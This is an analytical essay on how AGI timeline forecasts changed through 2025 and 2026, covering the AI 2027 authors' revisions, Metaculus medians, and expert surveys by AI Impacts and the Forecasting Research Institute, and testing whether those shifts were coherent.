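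The confusion is understandable, because the scenario's date meant several things even to its authors. In episode 50 of AXRP, an AI safety podcast, Lifland said that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication the median had moved later, but most of the team still considered 2027 close to the most likely year. *Introducing AI 2027* adds that changing the date would have been annoying, and suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

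A commenter on *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* also argues that a scenario written by repeatedly asking what is most likely to happen next will finish too early. Each step might most likely take a year, but if any step could take much longer, the whole sequence will probably take longer than the sum of the most likely times.

Voss (2026) repeated the mistake in October 2026, after it had been corrected. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 in January 2026. His January median was December 2030, and he had since moved it earlier.

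### The dates come forward again

Much of the group's 2026 work concerns the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group expects it to arrive before AGI, so forecasts of its arrival date belong in a separate series.

| Median for an automated coder | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
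| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo's coder date moved about two years earlier in seven months. The November 2027 in this table is a coder date, so comparing it with his AGI median of December 2030 would repeat the newspapers' mistake in the opposite direction.

Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their forecasts in April partly because METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, had published a new version of its measurements, and newly tested models continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought an automated coder would need to handle, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

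The August changes were smaller. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecast the coder's arrival separately from METR's measurements, from how much AI speeds up programmers and from AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo also compared events with *AI 2027* and thought they were moving at about 75% of the scenario's pace, which pointed to mid-2027.

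The same update changed the question to assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without a government slowdown, for example. AI Futures Project admits that it had been unclear about this before, and that some of its forecasters were already making the assumption. For the others, this change alone should make the dates earlier.

A much larger revision came in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would have been unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They all now expected a *superhuman AI researcher*, an AI that could replace a company's whole human research staff, in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had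 given this milestone a 50% chance before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030.

The authors gave probabilities between 35% and 65% that AGI, which they defined as AI that outperforms top experts, would arrive before 2028. The 65% seems likely to be Kokotajlo's, because he had the shortest timelines in August. If so, his median was back in 2027, where it had been in January 2025.

Naam disputes the evidence behind this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI that it performs much worse on real work than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, the forecasters are wrong about AI and their new dates are too early, but that wouldn't make the revisions incoherent.

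### Could they have seen it coming?

There are good reasons to think Kokotajlo and Lifland could have avoided some of these revisions. Kokotajlo revised his AGI median ten times between 2018 and November 2026, leaving out the small August change. He moved it earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier twice, so the direction changed only twice. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, regardless of the one before, the chance of two or fewer changes of direction would have been about 9%. Several successive revisions in 2025 seem to reflect the same discovery, that progress was slower than in *AI 2027*, and a forecaster who saw this in August might have gone straight to the January figure. Lifland remembers drifting towards the views of the people around him, which is also hard to describe as learning something new about AI.

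The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism about November. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he agrees with the direction of the revisions but says many should have come months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress all along. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he says a major revision in response to METR's report is a sign of an earlier mistake. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-times speed-up.

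In their defence, the forecasters can name a surprise for most of the large moves. Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November 2026. A coherent person who sees something she gave a 4% chance can multiply her probability for a related claim by as much as 25, so a jump of two or three years doesn't show incoherence. A large revision also doesn't by itself show an earlier mistake, as Mowshowitz suggests it does, because unlikely things sometimes happen to people with sound forecasts. His stronger point is that the companies' statements had already made this surprise more likely. The 4% also came from a model, and forecasters who know that their model may be wrong should usually give improbable results a higher chance than the model does.

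The 9% is weak evidence too. A median isn't necessarily as likely to move earlier as later, and years without AGI push it later. We are also looking at this record because *AI 2027* became famous and Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates moved a lot. Nobody has compiled a similar list for most forecasters whose dates stayed the same. The two records aren't independent either, since the men share a model and Lifland's argument led to one of Kokotajlo's revisions.

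Changes of mood or attention could explain some of the smaller moves. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), another forecaster first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then looked at his own numbers more closely and decided he was near Lifland. He said his views weren't very stable on reflection.

The movement test isn't decisive either. Suppose again that the 65% was Kokotajlo's. His probability of AGI by the end of 2027 was then at least 50% in January 2025, at most 27% when his median had reached 2030, and 65% in November 2026. The squared movements add up to at least 0.2, which is more than we would expect on average, since his uncertainty, p(1 − p), has hardly fallen. But for a coherent forecaster who starts at 50%, total movement becomes implausible only at about 1.3.

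Uncertainty may even grow for a while. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should make the group more certain about when the automated coder would arrive. The group replied that it should on average, but that evidence for later dates could spread the remaining probability over more years.

From these medians we can rule out the passage of time as the main cause of the 2025 slip and estimate roughly how much news Kokotajlo needed to justify it. We can't tell whether he gave that news the right weight, because that depends on how likely he had thought it beforehand. Forecasts that give more than a median would help. In August 2026 he gave the automated coder a 10% chance by January 2027, a 50% chance by November 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. If January 2027 had ended with no automated coder and no other news, his median should have moved only to early 2028,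 two to four months later. He would have needed a reason to move it further or to leave it unchanged.

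## Group forecasts: Metaculus and expert surveys

The most often quoted AGI forecasts pool the views of hundreds or thousands of people into one number, such as an average or a median. Conservation of expected evidence applies to one person's probabilities, and a pooled forecast can drift in a predictable direction even when every member of the group is coherent.

### Why an average can drift

Suppose Ann and Ben both start at 50% for AGI by 2040. Each then sees an independent piece of evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. If both pieces point towards AGI, Ann and Ben both say 70%, so their average is also 70%. If they share their evidence, they both say 84%, because each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, taking them from 1 to 49/9.

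Neither Ann nor Ben made a mistake by forecasting 70%. Ann thought there was a 58% chance that Ben's evidence agreed with hers, which would raise her forecast to 84%, and a 42% chance that it didn't, which would lower it to 50%, so her expected forecast was still 70%. But anyone who saw that the average forecast was 70% could work out that their evidence agreed and predict the rise to 84%.

In Nordhaus's test, Ann and Ben's average looks sluggish because it rises 20 points and then another 14. This may partly explain why the consensus of economic forecasters looked slow to Lahiri and Zhao even though the individual forecasters didn't.

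We can't correct for this by always moving an average further from 50%. If Ann and Ben had read the same report, they would learn nothing from each other, and 70% would be right. AGI forecasters have mostly seen the same AI systems and test results, so their evidence overlaps a great deal, but nobody knows exactly how much.

A second kind of drift comes from years that pass without AGI. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving each year and another gives it 2%.

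| AGI by the end of 2030 | January 2027 | January 2028, no AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster with a 20% yearly hazard | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| Forecaster with a 2% yearly hazard | 7.8% | 5.9% |
| Average of the two | 33.4% | 27.3% |
| One coherent person who starts with the averaged view | 33.4% | 25.2% |

A year without AGI is evidence for the second forecaster's view, since she gave it a 98% chance and the first gave it only 80%. A single person who was undecided between their views would now lean towards the second. The average still weights them equally, so it falls too little. If we treat the average as a probability forecast, there is an 11% chance of AGI in 2027, and the expected value of next January's average is 0.11 × 100% + 0.89 × 27.3%, or 35.3%. That is two percentage points higher than today's average, even though both forecasters are coherent.

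### New members and old forecasts

A pooled forecast can also change because different people are answering, even if no one has changed their mind. Epoch AI analysed a survey by the AI Digest, which recruited 421 forecasters mainly through posts on X and a newsletter. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. At about the same time, AI Impacts asked nearly the same question of researchers who publish at leading conferences, and their pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042. If a platform's early users resembled the researchers and its later ones resembled the AI Digest's respondents, its median could move years earlier without any news about AI.

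Many people also make one forecast and never return to it. Suppose a hundred forecasters say 2040, and then news comes out that would persuade each of them to say 2035. If five update each week, the average date moves three months earlier every week for twenty weeks, even though all the news came out on the first day.

Metaculus reduces this lag by giving recent forecasts more weight. Its rule of thumb is that about √n new forecasts are enough to substantially change the pooled number on a question with n forecasters. When one of its AGI questions had 298 forecasters, that threshold was about 17. The question's median moved from 2043 to 2039 in a week when it received almost that many new forecasts.

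With 1,800 forecasters, √n is only 42. One weighting that behaves this way gives the kth-oldest forecast a weight proportional to e^√k, so the newest 42 forecasts carry about 40% of the total weight. The pooled number therefore depends heavily on the most recent forecasters, who may have come because of exciting news. And because the weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age, the number doesn't change if nobody forecasts for three months, whereas a coherent forecaster's number usually would.

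### Metaculus's dates for AGI

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, by the site user Anthony (2020), is about a single system that can pass several language tests and play a video game. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has stricter criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on another forecasting site, lists some of them. One is that the system can reliably pass for human in a two-hour conversation with judges who can send it images and audio and are trying to expose it as a machine.

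The table shows the medians on six dates. The February 2026 figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, and the March figure comes from a later copy on the same site.

| Date | Weakly general AI | Years remaining | First general AI | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | April 2027 | 1.6 | July 2032 | 6.9 |
| End of October 2025 | October 2027 | 2.0 | June 2033 | 7.6 |
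| Late February 2026 | – | – | April 2033 | 7.1 |
| Mid-March 2026 | – | – | September 2032 | 6.5 |
| Late July 2026 | August 2028 | 2.1 | October 2032 | 6.2 |
| Late October 2026 | September 2027 | 0.9 | November 2030 | 4.0 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, or about 1.5 years per year. The passage of time alone should have moved it even further, so the shift is not evidence that forecasters had become more pessimistic. In August 2025, they gave a 25% chance of weakly general AI by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. Interpolating between these dates gives about a 36% chance of arrival by late July 2026. Removing that 36% puts the median of the remaining distribution between May and July 2029. The actual median was August 2028, at least nine months earlier.

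The median date for the first general AI shows the same pattern. Based on the quartiles in October 2025, nine months without significant news should have moved it from June 2033 to the autumn of 2034. Instead, it moved eight months earlier. So forecasters on both questions were, on balance, responding to news that suggested faster progress, or newcomers with shorter timelines were replacing them.

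By 26 October 2026, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI had moved about one year earlier than in July, to 3 September 2027, and the median for the first general AI had moved about two years earlier, to 8 November 2030. Time passing without news can't move a median earlier, but there had been plenty of news about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that by September AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. An AI also seemed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, though nobody has formally validated the result. Over the whole fourteen months, the median for weakly general AI moved less than five months later. Anyone who had projected July's rate of 1.5 years per year forward would have been wrong within three months.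 The medians may have moved again since, because Lifland and colleagues published their large November revision two weeks after these figures.

The lower quartile of the October forecast for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, more than a month in the past. The pooled forecast therefore gave at least a 25% chance that such a system already existed, although the question was still open. Some forecasters may believe that an existing system meets the criteria and only needs testing. Others probably chose their dates long ago and haven't updated them to exclude the years that have passed. Ruling out all dates before 26 October moves the median about a year later, to the autumn of 2028.

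The medians for related questions don't add up either. The median forecast for the time between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI was 28 months. Adding that to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI. Medians don't have to add up, and adding them tends to give too early a date when both waits could be very long. Different groups of forecasters also answered the two questions, with only 357 people forecasting the gap and about 1,900 forecasting the first general AI.

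Following a fixed date gives a steadier picture. By February 2025, if not earlier, the median forecast for the first general AI was 4 April 2030, which means a 50% chance by that day. Interpolating between the quartiles of later forecasts puts the chance by the same date at about 33% in October 2025 and about 45% a year later. The months that passed without AGI could explain the whole fall to 33% only if nearly all of the forecasters' first 25% of probability, which covered the period up to October 2026, had originally fallen before November 2025. They probably also concluded, as Kokotajlo did, that progress in 2025 was slower than they had expected.

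These movements are small compared with an earlier fall. Forethought reports that, over five years, the average forecast wait for AGI on Metaculus shrank from about fifty years to about five. The passage of time explains at most five years of that roughly 45-year drop.

If the hazard rate is constant, a median forecast of AGI in fifty years implies a 13% chance of AGI within ten years. Five years later, the median forecast had moved to the end of that ten-year period, so the probability of AGI by then had risen to 50%. A coherent forecaster who starts at 13% has at most a 26% chance of ever reaching 50%. The forecasters may have seen something they had thought fairly unlikely, or their initial probability may have been too low. New members with shorter timelines could also explain part of the change.

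### Did Yudkowsky see it coming?

Part of that fall took place in the spring of 2022. On 18 April, after Metaculus forecasters had brought their date for AGI about five years closer, Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that the evidence behind the change hadn't shifted his own view at all. He asked what they thought their forecast would be in three years. On 12 May, he pointed out that they had moved the date about as far again, in response to Gato, a DeepMind model that could handle both language and video games.

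Jotto999 wrote a post criticising Yudkowsky for boasting. In the comments, Yudkowsky called his April remark "a successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one". Jotto999 replied that Yudkowsky had never stated a probability distribution, and could have said he was only asking a question if the forecast hadn't moved. Jotto999 also objected that a change in Metaculus forecasters' views doesn't show when AGI will arrive, so it can't show that Yudkowsky's own view was right or not extreme enough.

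Another commenter, artifex, argued that almost anyone would have expected the date to move five years earlier at some point in the next three years. To illustrate, artifex put the chance of such a move at 80%, and the chance of a five-year move *later* in the same period at 85%. Both moves soon happened, as the median went from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 in September, and then to March 2038 some time after that.

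These two predictions are compatible because artifex counted moves between any two moments. Coherence sets a stricter limit on moves from a fixed starting point. A forecaster who gives AGI a 35% chance of arriving at least five years before her current median date can give at most a 70% chance that her median will ever move five or more years earlier than it is now.

To show that he had foreseen the direction, Yudkowsky would have needed to say beforehand that he expected the date to move earlier *on average*, and by how much. That expectation would have been coherent, because anyone who thinks they are better informed than a group should expect the group's forecast to move towards theirs. But he didn't give a number, and one move in the right direction is weak evidence when large moves in both directions are common.

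People also disagreed about whether Gato was news. Kokotajlo sided with Yudkowsky, arguing that Gato only combined components that researchers had already published, so Metaculus forecasters should have updated earlier. But David Johnston, one of those forecasters, said he had doubted whether anyone would bother to build one system that did both language and games, as the question required. Gato removed that doubt, and he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. So part of the change may have been a reasonable response to the question's wording, even if Gato revealed little about how close AGI was.

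The seven-year move *later* between July and September 2022 is harder to defend. For two months without AGI arriving to explain it, forecasters would have had to believe that AGI was more than eighty times as likely to arrive in those months as in an average two-month period between the old median date and the new one. The pooled forecast even gave a 4% chance that AGI had already arrived. artifex blamed such faults on a lack of time and attention. Metaculus forecasters are nearly all unpaid, there are thousands of questions, and at the time only 601 people had earned more than 1,000 points, which took very little forecasting. But artifex added that people who notice such inconsistencies aren't necessarily better forecasters.

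### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions barely changed over the first three rounds, including the one about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive.

In the 2023 round, half the respondents to the HLMI question saw a *fixed-probabilities* version, in which they gave the number of years until HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist. The other half saw a *fixed-years* version, in which they gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Despite its name, the fixed-years version is a rolling-window question, because "within 20 years" ran to 2036 in the first round and to 2044 in the latest. The 50% answer in the fixed-probabilities version is a median number of years remaining.

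To combine the two versions, AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each person's three answers, averages the resulting curves, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. For example, a gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so it can't represent a respondent who thinks HLMI may never arrive.

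Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, gives the 50% dates for all four rounds. Assuming a constant hazard, we can convert each date into a probability of HLMI by 2042. The last column shows what that probability would have been if the researchers had kept the previous round's view and learned only that HLMI hadn't arrived.

| Survey | 50% date | Years away | HLMI by 2042 | Expected from the previous round after quiet time alone |
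|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 33% | – |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 31% | 27% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 42% | 30% |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 50% | 41% |

Between 2016 and 2022 the date hardly moved, and the probability for 2042 fell slightly. This might suggest that researchers learned nothing from six years of AI progress. But with a constant hazard, six quiet years should have moved the date to 2067 and lowered the probability to 27%. They must have seen some encouraging news, unless they had thought from the start that HLMI was much less likely in those six years than later on. (A later analysis by AI Impacts gives 2060 for the 2022 round, which hardly affects the comparison.)

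The passage of time can't explain the twelve-year fall between the 2022 and 2023 surveys either. ChatGPT came out between the two, so a large revision isn't surprising. But some of the difference could also come from the broader sample, since AI Impacts went from about 700 respondents who had published at two venues to 2,778 who had published at six.

The 2024 round used the same six venues as the 2023 one, so those two are easier to compare. Still, only about 10% of the invited researchers replied, leaving 1,580 respondents after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples. If the people who know most about the newest systems drop out of the sample, its forecasts may lag behind events even if everyone still in it updates perfectly.

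The researchers' answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026. With a constant hazard, those months without HLMI would have moved their date from 2042 to about 2044, but the researchers must also have seen a great deal of news about AI. The 2042 date therefore isn't evidence of what they thought in September 2026.

The question's wording changed the forecasts more than eight years of news did. In the latest round, the 50% date for machines being able to automate every *occupation* was 2098, 56 years later than the date for HLMI. Yet machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. AI Impacts says it isn't clear why the answers differ so much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert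 surveys. It also warns that respondents may be unusually optimistic about what AI can achieve.

The survey's p(doom) figures show how suddenly a pooled median can move. The median probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a few changed answers can move the median from one round number to the next. When AI Impacts combined all three versions of the question, 51% of the 2024 respondents gave at least 10%, so the median would have been lower if a few in every hundred had said 5% instead.

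### The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters every few months. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article comparing AGI forecasts, reports that in spring 2026 the panel's median date for AGI was 2050. AGI here meant AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human.

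This seems to put the panel's experts about eighteen years behind Metaculus forecasters, whose median for the first general AI was October 2032 that July. But the 2050 date comes with a condition. As the institute explains in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts' median probability for that was 80%. If we treat the medians as one person's view, she gives AGI by 2050 a chance of:

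0.8 × 50% = 40%

Her unconditional median is therefore later than 2050. If we spread the rest of her probability evenly over the second half of the century, the median falls around 2062.

Because the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, it can also move in ways that an unconditional median wouldn't. If experts concluded that AGI will probably not come this century unless current methods succeed soon, the 80% probability would fall, but the conditional date would move earlier. This is because in most of the remaining scenarios where AGI arrives before 2100, it would arrive early. A newspaper that reported only the date would make the experts seem to have become more optimistic.

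The date also depends on when panelists recognise AGI, which could be years after it arrives if they disagree about whether a system qualifies. A reader who drops this condition mistakes a forecast of the panel's future opinion for a forecast of when AGI will exist. After a critic raised this problem with one of the panel's earlier reports, the institute reworded its results.

The difference between the panel's 2050 and AI Impacts' 2042 does not show that experts moved their timelines eight years later between 2024 and 2026, because the two surveys asked different people about different things, and only one assumed that the event would happen this century. A single median also hides wide disagreement within a panel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that in 2025 a quarter of the institute's experts gave an 81% chance to AI solving a Millennium Prize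 problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%.

The panel's short-range forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. He also underestimated progress himself, forecasting that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a level it had passed by the end of 2025.

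Todd explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often chose numbers halfway between the fast and slow trends. A coherent forecaster who thought the two trends equally likely would do much the same, and would be too low on almost every question if the fast trend continued. Because these errors share a cause, they are closer to one wrong guess than to a dozen independent ones. They should still have led the forecasters to expect faster progress afterwards, and Todd says he had made that correction by the end of 2025.
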